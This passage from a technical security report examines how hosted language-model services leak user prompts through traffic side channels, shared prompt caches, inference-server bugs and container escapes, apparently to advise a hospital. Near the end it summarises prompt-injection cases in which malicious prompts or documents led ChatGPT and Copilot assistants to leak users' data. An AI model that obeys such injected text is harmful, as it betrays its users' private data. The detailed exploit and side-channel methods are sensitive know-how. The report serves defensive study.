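Many different sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths. For example, almost 800,000 combinations of a four-letter noun followed by a five-letter noun could complete "She has a … and a …". The researchers therefore trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences, using each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. They also trained it on sample answers from the target assistant, because assistants tend to repeat stock phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of answers and identified the topic of 55 per cent.

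Cloudflare, which hosts models, responded by adding random-length text to each piece of output. Other providers also added padding, or put several tokens in each packet. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), these changes have made the original attack ineffective. OpenAI now adds random characters by default, although developers who trust the network can turn this off to save bandwidth (OpenAI, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*). An operator who hosts a model may have to add the padding themselves, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues did when they tested padding on vLLM.

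### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that a conversation was about a particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering, used a language model to write 100 questions about it, and sent each question 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained three types of classifier on the packet sizes and timings: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and two neural networks, an LSTM and a version of BERT.

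Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, where 100 per cent is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100 per cent and timing alone gave 64 per cent.

The data contained almost as many questions about money laundering as about everything else, whereas real traffic would contain very few. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. The attack would still detect a fifth of the target conversations for 17 models, and half for eight of those, with no false alarms.

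These projections rest on a small sample. For four models, the projected precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the share of target conversations caught rose from a fifth to a half. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions (a fifth of the total) would produce exactly that drop. If the test set was that size, finding no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 800, or a dozen for every 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these figures. Their experiment shows a strong signal, but it does not show that anyone could monitor a large population without false alarms.

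The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, states that because of padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk on its Azure service. The classifier's score there fell only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, but a small drop can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main test, a model with a score of 93.4 per cent had a projected precision of 2.3 per cent when set to catch a tenth of the target conversations. iTnews, in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

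Encrypted traffic can reveal what kind of prompt a user sent even when the model is hosted locally. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic from ten models on their own server. With the model held fixed, they could tell which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a request for code or a summary, 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing.

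### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding adds a signal that remains even if the server hides the length of each token. A step yields several tokens when the large model accepts the drafted ones, but only one when the model rejects the first draft token, so the sequence of tokens per step differs from answer to answer. An observer can see this pattern in the packet sizes if the server sends each step's tokens together, or in the gaps between packets if it sends them separately.

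Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether the sizes of encrypted packets reveal what a user asked a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away. The user asked one of 50 medical questions, and the attacker had trained a classifier on 30 recordings of each. At a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers fairly consistent, the attack identified the question 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. At 1.0, where answers vary more, accuracy fell to 24 per cent.

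Gaps between packets were much less informative. The researchers identified the question from them 14.4 per cent of the time at the lower temperature, and 6.4 per cent when they simulated a busy server. An operator can remove the signal by turning off speculative decoding, but Wei and colleagues note that the technique typically makes inference two to five times faster.

### Recovering a whole conversation

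Zhang, Wu and colleagues designed their attack, NetEcho, to recover both the question and the answer. Their medical test resembles the hospital's form, because software turned structured records into prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a given list fitted best. A second test used legal clauses. The attacker could be a colleague who uses the same application and has recorded several thousand of their own conversations with it. The attack then works as follows:

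1. A classifier estimates the topic of the victim's conversation and finds recorded conversations with similar traffic.
2. A language model on the attacker's computer writes a similar answer, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
3. A second model guesses the victim's prompt. The attacker sends several guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic is closest to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

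The researchers tried this on six combinations of models and software, including DeepSeek, GPT-4o and vLLM. The classifier picked the right topic from a list of ten in 73 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50 per cent similar to the original, and reported an average success rate of 95 per cent.

That threshold is easy to meet when all the prompts are alike. The table shows the texts' character-level similarity, first for the recorded examples the attack started from and then for its final reconstructions.

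| Text | Recorded examples | Final reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 32% | 33–85% |
| Medical prompts | 60% | 64–70% |
| Legal answers | 42% | 49–94% |
| Legal prompts | 31% | 44–47% |

The medical prompts were already 60 per cent similar before the attack reconstructed anything, so most of what it "recovered" there was standard wording that a colleague would already know. The attack gained more on answers, particularly in the legal test. The classifier's result is more worrying for the hospital, because identifying a patient's disease is enough to breach their privacy.

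NetEcho also worked against some applications whose model provider used padding or batching. These defences protect only the connection between the provider and the application, which then streams the text to its users, often one token at a time and without padding. In these cases, the classifier still identified the topic about 90 per cent of the time. The hospital would therefore need to protect the connection between the form and the ward, as well as any connection between the form's software and the inference server.

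### What a fixed template changes

A template that asks for free text makes the eavesdropper's task easier, because the attacker can train on the exact wording that every request uses. When users asked the 50 questions in the same words as the training data, Wei and colleagues measured accuracy between 52 and 99.6 per cent, depending on how the server drafted tokens. When users rephrased the questions, accuracy was at most 19 to 40 per cent. In another test, all 50 questions began "What are the symptoms of" and differed only in the disease, and accuracy reached 91 to 99.6 per cent. Exact identification would be harder among the hospital's 5,000 diagnoses.

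A template that allows only a one-word answer removes most of the signal if the possible answers have the same length. YES is one character longer than NO, so an observer who knows the template could infer the answer from the size of the encrypted packet. The limit of log₂(m) bits per answer does not prevent this, because it applies only to what the caller receives. The operator can fix this by sending 1 or 0 instead. The server should also hold back the answer until it is complete, since a model that reasons before it answers would otherwise stream text of varying length.

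The size of the request can also leak information, because a long diagnosis makes a larger packet than a short one. This could narrow 5,000 possible diagnoses considerably. If nurses choose from a menu, the form can send a fixed-length code instead of the diagnosis's name.

The total time may still depend on the answer. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studied templates that ask a model to put a text into one of two classes and explain its choice. Explanations for one class tended to be longer and so took more time to write. The observer knew the task, saw the length of the input, and measured the time until the whole answer arrived. With GPT-4o over the internet, the observer could identify the class about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

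That result came from templates whose worked examples widened the difference in length. With examples of equal length, and an attacker who knew the exact number of tokens, the attack averaged 63 to 67 per cent on Gemma2-9B, a smaller model. An operator can therefore reduce the leak by choosing examples of equal length. Asking for a 60-word explanation was less dependable. It cut the attack's success from 88 to 62 per cent on GPT-4o but barely changed it on Gemma, where it rose from 79 to 80 per cent.

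### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Wei and colleagues compared several defences for streamed answers. The table shows how accurately the attack identified a question from a set of 50 under each of three token-drafting methods.

| Defence | Model drafts for itself | Small model drafts | Drafts from stored text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 49% | 100% | – |
| Up to 48 random bytes per packet | Near 2% | Near 2% | 27% | 5 to 9 times as much data |
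| Tokens from 20 steps sent together | 9% | 11% | 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much data |

The figure of 230 in the last row overstates the increase in traffic because it excludes the formatting sent with the text. With 264 bytes of formatting per packet, as on DeepSeek's interface, the packets would become about five times larger. An answer sent in 500 packets would total less than a megabyte, which a hospital network can easily carry.

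Padding to a constant size hides the length of the text in each packet, but not the number of packets or the gaps between them. How much these signals reveal depends on the server. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the number of tokens in each group remained visible after padding, and tested their classifier on that signal alone. It did no better than chance on GPT-4o, but identified the topic 61 to 78 per cent of the time on vLLM with speculative decoding. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on web browsing, where attackers got around defences against one signal by using another.

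Dummy packets disguise both size and timing, but a few are not enough. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues added one for every five real packets, the classifier was still at least 77 per cent accurate in five of six tests. Adding one for every real packet cut its accuracy to between 12 and 39 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or tested a version that doubled or tripled the traffic, which lowered their classifier's score for GPT-4o mini only from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent. Sending five tokens at a time had a similar effect for that model but removed most of the risk for most of the others.

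Turning streaming off avoids these patterns, and Microsoft recommends it to users concerned about privacy. To hide the length and total time as well, the operator has to pad every answer to the longest expected length and delay the faster ones to match. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated how much this would slow translation, where the length of the output can reveal the language. Response times would rise by about 13 per cent on average for two models and 93 per cent for a third, whose Korean translations needed about twice as many tokens as those in other languages. If the hospital's answers ranged from one line to a full page, every nurse would wait as long as a full page takes.

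## Measurements of commercial AI services

The risk that cache attacks pose to paying customers depends on how companies set up their services. An outsider can't inspect the servers, but can open two accounts, send a prompt from one, and check whether the other gets a faster reply to the same prompt. If it does, the two accounts share a cache. Researchers control both accounts, so they can run this test without accessing anyone else's private text. The test can show that a leak was possible on a particular day, but not whether anyone had exploited it.

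### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that sell access to language models. They ran the tests in September and early October 2024, using prompts of 5,000 random letters, each counting as one token. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so a new prompt should always miss the cache.

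To try for a hit, the victim's account sent a random prompt up to 25 times. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and timed the reply. For a miss, the attacker sent an unrelated random prompt. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(t) is the share of replies that arrive within time t, the test looks for the largest gap between the two sets:

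$$D = \max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr]$$

Without a shared cache, both sets contain only misses and D should be small. The researchers reported a cache only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. Network delays affect both sets alike, so they can hide a cache but should not cause a false detection.

Eight of the 17 providers had a detectable cache, and seven of them each shared their cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reused prompts only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

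If the hospital bought such a service, sharing within an organisation would not protect its staff from each other, because nurses and researchers would normally belong to the same organisation. Gu, Li and colleagues suggest that companies create separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see each other's information.

A negative result is less informative than a positive one because the test can miss a cache. DeepSeek told customers how many of their tokens came from its cache, yet the researchers could not detect that cache from response times. The test may also have missed caches at some of the other providers that passed.

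Even where the test found a cache, a single response time often didn't show clearly whether a prompt had hit it. The average precision for separating attempted hits from misses using one response time was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it fell towards 0.5 as the matching text got shorter. For the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, the test gave a clear result only after the victim had sent the same prompt 25 times, perhaps because each provider had several servers with separate caches. A prompt sent only once might therefore have gone undetected.

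The researchers privately warned the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The figure of seven providers therefore describes these services in autumn 2024 and was already out of date when the paper appeared.

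Gu, Li and colleagues also tried but failed to recover prompts one token at a time. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, a single mistake ruined every later guess, and they could not repeat a measurement once their own guess was in the cache. They considered the attack by Song, Pang and colleagues unlikely to threaten real services at the time, partly because its experiments had no network delays. But they noted that prompts with a known template and blanks for personal information might be easier to attack, which fits the results of the field-guessing experiments on medical forms.

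### Many customers behind one account

Providers that separate caches by account assume that each account belongs to one customer, but a gateway's account may serve many. A gateway, or relay, lets customers reach models at many providers through one service. It often forwards all their requests under its own account, so the provider treats them as coming from one customer.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this on OpenRouter, a popular gateway, in November and December 2025. The study covered one model at each of three providers and compared three routes: straight to the provider, through OpenRouter as usual, and through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. It tested each route with one account and with two, for a total of 18 configurations and about 9,000 requests. The attacker's prompt shared its first 3,891 tokens with the victim's and differed in the last 205.

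Fahey timed the replies and also read the count of cached tokens that some providers return with each answer. The table shows whether one customer's prompt produced cache hits for another customer.

| Provider | Direct | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No | Yes, in 100% of requests | No |
| Fireworks | No | Yes, average reply of 386 ms instead of 428 ms | No |
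| OpenAI | No | Yes, in 4.8% of requests | No |

The cached-token count was often a more reliable sign of a cache hit than response time. For Groq through OpenRouter, the timing difference between hits and misses was not statistically significant, but the count showed a hit every time. When Fahey used one account to contact Groq directly, hits were slower on average than misses. Delaying replies would therefore do little to hide cache hits if the service still returned the count.

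Fahey writes that an attacker could use this sharing to reconstruct other customers' prompts, and credits the earlier audit with showing that such attacks were feasible. But Gu, Li and colleagues had reported that their attempts at reconstruction failed, and CacheProbe did not recover any text either. CacheProbe's evidence supports only the claim that OpenRouter's customers could confirm a guess about another customer's prompt.

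Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The following summer, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, still found cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts. They also wanted to know which part of a gateway caused it, so they used a test with four requests:

1. Alice's account sends a long random text.
2. Bob's account sends the same text.
3. Alice's account sends it again.
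4. Bob's account sends a different random text.

In a typical positive result, the provider counted 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens across four requests. The second count shows that Bob's request used the cache created by Alice's prompt. The third, from Alice's repeat, confirms that the cache was working, and the fourth confirms that the provider did not report hits for text nobody had sent before. If Alice's repeat missed the cache, the researchers called the test inconclusive so that they would not mistake a broken cache for a private one.

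The researchers ran the test on five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. They connected both customers to one provider account on each gateway. Bob's request reused Alice's text on all five, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Because the researchers set up the pooling themselves, these ten results show its effect but not how common it is among operators. Pooling is likely if an operator keeps the default settings, though, because none of the five gateways chose a provider account according to the customer by default. The sharing stopped when the researchers gave Alice and Bob separate provider accounts on NewAPI and LiteLLM.

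Large gateways can't easily give every customer a separate account. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with one organisation and more than 100 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace.

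To see how widespread the sharing was on OpenRouter, Sun, Cai and colleagues chose 28 closed chat models from one week of its rankings, before they knew any results. They found sharing on at least one route for 12 models and none on the tested route for one. Tests of 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models with sharing carried 33.7 per cent of the sample's token volume. This does not mean that a third of the traffic was exposed, because the researchers used only one pair of accounts and counted a model as positive even if its other routes were private.

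They also found four gateways that other people were running with two of the five open-source programs. Three of these gateways shared caches between customers at least some of the time. Bob's account got a hit in only two of nine valid tests on one of the three, and in only one of eight on another.

The hospital's form is also a small gateway. It may require each nurse to log in, but if it sends every prompt to the inference server under one identity, the server cannot distinguish between nurses. Giving each account its own cache salt would not separate them unless the form also forwarded each nurse's identity.

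### How much text an attacker recovered

Sun, Cai and colleagues recovered secret text, rather than only confirming guesses, on one commercial route to a Grok model. The victim, a second account of theirs, sent about 960 words that the attacker knew, followed by eight secret words. Each secret word came from a list of four, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits. The attacker recovered all eight words in order.

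The route counted cached tokens individually, so the right word raised the count by one. Because their own guesses could enter the cache, the researchers also sent each guess after a similar text that the victim had never used, and compared the counts. They then repeated the whole procedure without the victim's prompt, and the difference disappeared. The experiment took 258 requests: 128 for the attack, 128 for the repeat and two to put the victim's text in the cache.

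Sixteen bits is less than the information in an eight-digit account number, about 26.6 bits. Two runs with eight candidates per word stopped early because one guess in each run missed the cache even for text that should have been there. The researchers calculate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words from a list of 2,048. They found no stable commercial setting in which an attacker could recover arbitrary text.

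The outcome also depends on how precisely the service reports cached tokens. Some routes round the count down to a multiple of 128, which hides a correct guess only if the template happens to be a suitable length. If the hospital used such a route, a guess with the right diagnosis would match all 2,043 tokens of the prompt, and one with a wrong diagnosis would match the first 2,000. The service would report 1,920 for both. If the closing instructions were five tokens longer, it would report 2,048 for the right guess, and an attacker could tell that guess from the wrong ones.

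### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, measured what people and automated systems did with prompts, whereas the audits measured what an attacker could do. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes planting unique secrets in about two million prompts to AI services. If somebody used a secret, Moore's team knew which prompt they had read.

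*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the kinds of bait: keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords for remote login, web addresses and references to private code. Each secret was sent in only one prompt, to one provider, between July and November 2026. Moore's team controlled the systems that the secrets pointed to, so they could see every attempt to use a secret.

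The bait exposed break-ins at three companies that host models. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos is almost certain that they also copied real customers' prompts, which the companies were processing at the same time.

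Prompts can also leak without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request and can read it by switching on logging. Some sellers, apparently individuals working from home, tried the planted passwords. At one Chinese AI laboratory, automated systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts Moore's team sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained.

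MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later said that its security monitoring had logged web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. It turned this off for the routes it had identified and said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some as a precaution. The label means that a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. It can't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, and some of the stolen requests carried the label. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

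These thieves obtained whole prompts without guessing any words, while the best attack on a commercial cache recovered 16 bits from a victim that the researchers controlled. Break-ins and logging are therefore the better-documented danger for customers of a hosted service. The hospital avoids much of that danger by running its own model, because its prompts never reach a provider or reseller, but it still has to protect any copies it keeps. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder downloaded customers' prompts that Together AI had saved for testing, after a coding agent published the credential that unlocked them.

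Moore's results can't be used to calculate a leak rate. Three break-ins is a minimum, because anyone who read a prompt but ignored the bait would have gone unnoticed. Dividing the number of stolen prompts by two million would not give a reliable rate either, since a single intruder can take every request that arrives in an afternoon.

The bait was also poorly suited to catching someone who uses a timing channel. A random access key is among the hardest things to recover from a cache, because no language model can predict it. None of these studies observed a real attacker using a timing channel, and none was likely to, because researchers played both attacker and victim in the audits, and a stranger's cache test would look to the provider much like any other request.

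## Incidents in which isolation failed

In autumn 2026, Cloudflare and NEAR AI, two companies that host language models, each disclosed a failure in SGLang, the inference server both used. At Cloudflare, a bug put some customers' text into other customers' answers. At NEAR AI, an intruder gained control of a server. These were a direct leak and a break-in rather than side channels, since neither required timing replies or guessing words. They still matter to the hospital's plan because an operator who puts a model in a container usually relies on the container's isolation to prevent leaks, break-ins and side channels alike.

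### Other customers' text in 155 answers

On 27 August 2026, Cloudflare began offering the open model GLM-5.3 on its Workers AI service. Over the next two weeks, 155 of the model's answers contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

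Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so each prompt's KV cache has to travel over the network between them. The transfer uses remote direct memory access, which copies data from one memory to another without involving the CPU (Cloudflare, *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*).

The cache consists of fixed-size pages of memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, points out that the server does not clear these pages between requests but overwrites them. Inference software commonly does this because it saves time. The practice is safe only if the server fills every page with new data before the model reads it.

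Cloudflare had set the model's context window, the longest text it would accept, to 1,048,576 tokens. The memory pool on the prefill GPUs had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before the launch but expected SGLang to reject any prompt that didn't fit. What happened instead was this:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words.
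2. SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
3. A later check looked at whether the request had finished, but not at whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request carried on.
4. The prefill GPUs wrote one page of cache for the placeholder. The decode GPUs read all the pages they had reserved for the original prompt.
5. The remaining pages still held keys and values from earlier requests. The model treated them as its context and wrote a fluent answer, which the customer received with the usual code for success.

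If a page held 64 tokens, for example, a 700,000-token prompt would reserve about 10,900 pages, and only one of them would contain anything new.

According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the exposed data came from requests that other customers had made to the same model shortly before. Only a very long prompt could trigger the bug, but it could also expose data from customers who sent short prompts. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents. Someone who knew about it could have collected other people's text with a single request, without guessing any of it, but could not have chosen whose text they got.

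The bug had been visible for weeks before the launch. On 6 July, another SGLang user reported on GitHub that the server produced garbage after an aborted prefill, but did not recognise the garbage as a possible data leak. Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes and streaming but not whether the answers were correct, so a leaking answer passed. An operator could look for this kind of fault by putting a unique marker in each test prompt and searching the answers to all the other prompts for it.

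Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak to Cloudflare late on 8 September. Cloudflare reproduced it the next day, within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched server. Cloudflare's status page that day mentioned only "increased errors". Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, and Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare did not say there whether it had contacted the affected customers.

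Cloudflare enlarged the prefill pool to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. Its patched version of SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines, and a new check compares the pool size with the context window before each deployment. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes the GLM models as very hard to serve efficiently because of memory constraints, so other operators may well be tempted to run them with too small a pool.

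### Late writes between machines

After the leak, SGLang's developers described a related group of faults, which they call "distributed use-after-free". A use-after-free is an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In SGLang, this could happen when a user cancelled a request, or the request failed, while the prefill GPUs were still sending its cache. The decode machine released the cache's pages and gave them to another user's request, and the late data then overwrote part of that request's cache.

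In Cloudflare's case, the model read old data that nobody had overwritten. In a late write, the new request fills its pages correctly, but another user's data then overwrites some of that data. Checking that prompts fit in the pool would not prevent late writes, because they can happen with a prompt of any length.

Cornelißen reports that the fault affected default configurations from the 0.4 series of early 2025 onwards if they ran prefill and decode on separate servers and moved the cache with the transfer programs Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Neither fault affects a single server that does not transfer its cache this way, so the hospital, with one GPU, would not have been affected.

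SGLang 0.5.21 by default protects installations that use Mooncake or NIXL. Those that use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on 19 October 2026, and a few corrections came only in 0.5.23. Older series receive no fixes. Operators can also turn on a checksum, a short number calculated from the cache before and after the transfer, which lets the decode machine detect a changed page. The option is off by default because it takes extra computing, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

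Operators still have to check the size of the pool. SGLang logs it at startup, and if it is smaller than the context window, the operator should shorten the window. The pool size can change whenever operators change the model's weights, its numerical precision or how they split the model across GPUs, so checking only at installation is not enough.

SGLang's developers have since changed their general approach to settings the program cannot apply. According to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (4 December 2026), SGLang used to adjust or ignore some of these settings and continue with a warning. In the cases the new version covers, it does not start or it rejects the request, and the developers will treat any remaining silent change as a bug. The announcement also says that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so a single fault can have widespread effects.

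The new version replaces SGLang's old gateway with a router that does not yet support rate limiting or TLS encryption. Operators who relied on the gateway for these need another way to provide them after upgrading, or attackers will find it easier to test guesses against the cache and read network traffic.

### An intruder inside the inference server

NEAR AI sells access to models that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, which allowed someone elsewhere on the network to run their own program on the server. The intruder took control of one inference server and, from there, gained access to other parts of the company's infrastructure.

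On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode, though NEAR AI does not say that they did. The confirmed losses came from other systems. The intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with some users' plans and balances. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Logs exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations or uploaded files in its Private Chat service.

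The company revoked sessions and administrators' credentials, installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It also acknowledged that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside the protected environment. An inference server has to handle the prompt in readable form to compute an answer, so code running inside the server can read the prompt too.

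A container has the same weakness. An intruder who controls the hospital's inference server can read the prompts without escaping from its container. The container can still limit what the intruder does next. Synacktiv's server has no network interface, so an intruder would have no direct way to reach other systems or send the prompts out. They might have to extract the text through the server's answers to their own requests.

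NEAR AI did not publish the details of the flaw. Others that CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, lists for SGLang in 2026 show how an attacker can get in:

| Flaw | How an attacker reaches it | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15974 | An image address in a chat request | Files on the server and access to internal services |
| CVE-2026-15976 | A command that loads new model weights | The ability to run their own code |
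| CVE-2026-15977 | A page of server information, if the operator has set only an administrator's key | Access keys and details of the encryption key file |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Two addresses left open when the operator has set no keys | A copy of the model's weights |

The flaw in loading weights comes from pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. SGLang could fall back to reading these files unsafely, so a malicious model file could run code when the server opened it. This is another reason to be careful with models from public sites, besides the backdoors that Küchler and colleagues built into a model's calculations.

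None of these four routes passes through a text field. If the hospital's form is the only program that can contact the inference server, and it sends only the completed template, a nurse cannot supply an image address or load new weights. The fixed prompt then protects the server's software and limits what the model is asked. This protection is lost if the researchers, or anyone else on the hospital's network, can contact the server directly.

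### Escapes through NVIDIA's container software

An intruder can also start in a neighbouring container and break out of it. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the standard software for giving containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs, makes the GPU's driver files and devices available inside a container as it starts. To do this, the toolkit needs high privileges on the host. It also handles files from the container's image, the software package from which the container starts, and an attacker may have written that image.

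The security company Wiz found two ways to abuse this. NVIDIA rated both as critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10.

CVE-2024-0132 was a flaw in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit handled file paths. A malicious image could change where a path led after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it, which made the host's entire file system visible inside the container. The attacker could only read these files, but Wiz showed that the attacker could also connect to the socket that controls the host's containers and use it to start a new container with full privileges. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. Wiz then found a way around the fix, which NVIDIA closed in version 1.17.4 in February 2025.

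CVE-2025-23266 was simpler. While setting up a container, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with administrator privileges, but that program took some settings from the container image. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library of code before a program starts. An image could set it to its own library, and the helper would run that code as the host's administrator. Wiz's exploit needed only three lines in the file that builds the image. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, in July 2025.

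Researchers demonstrated both escapes, and neither discovery came from an attack on a real operator. The escapes are still serious for the hospital because it runs an image that somebody else built. If the toolkit was unpatched, a dishonest vendor, or a criminal who had tampered with the vendor's image, could have taken over the host and read every prompt and answer on it. Wiz concluded that operators should not rely on containers as their only barrier and should add another, such as a virtual machine, between customers who do not trust each other.

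### Separate containers with a shared store

AI assistants that run code usually run it in a container or other sandbox. In 2026, researchers found several ways to escape these sandboxes, some of which began with text the assistant read.

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, March 2026) described a hidden path to the internet from the isolated container in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files through this path. The researchers could also use the path to open a remote command line inside the container.

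*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Microsoft Copilot's sandbox. Once the victim asked Copilot about the document, the attacker could send it further prompts, read its replies and decide what to ask next. In a demonstration, the attacker read the victim's Microsoft 365 data this way.

Check Point's next finding, in September, concerned an internal store of software packages that all of ChatGPT's code containers could reach. The store ran on a program called Artifactory. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could share metadata through it. An attacker could use this to pass instructions to the assistant in a victim's account and get private data back, such as the contents of emails.

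Check Point called the flaw a "coerced insider" because the attacker gets the victim's assistant to misuse access it already has. Prompt injection can therefore turn an assistant into the cooperating sender that a covert channel needs, without anyone tampering with its software.

The channel had closed by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the store, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. Check Point warned that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses.

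The hospital's model only returns text, so an injected instruction could not make it write to a shared store. That would change if the hospital gave it tools, for example to search records or run calculations. The containers may also share services, such as a log collector, a folder or a local copy of a package store. If the vendor's container can read what the inference server writes there, it can obtain prompts without attacking the server's container.

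### What would have stopped each failure

Operators can separate customers more thoroughly by giving each one its own inference server on a dedicated machine. The table compares this with an ordinary container and a fixed template.

| Failure | Container | Separate server and machine | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's leak | No, because the data crossed inside one server | Yes | Only if every customer had to use one with a length limit |
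| Late writes in SGLang | No, for the same reason | Yes | No, because a short request can also trigger them |
| NEAR AI's intrusion | No, though it could limit the spread | Only for customers on other servers | Unknown, as it depends on how the intruder got in |
| NVIDIA toolkit escapes | No, because the container was what failed | Yes | No, because the attacker supplies an image |
| ChatGPT's package store | No, the containers were already separate | Only with a separate store as well | Yes, if it keeps out free text and documents |

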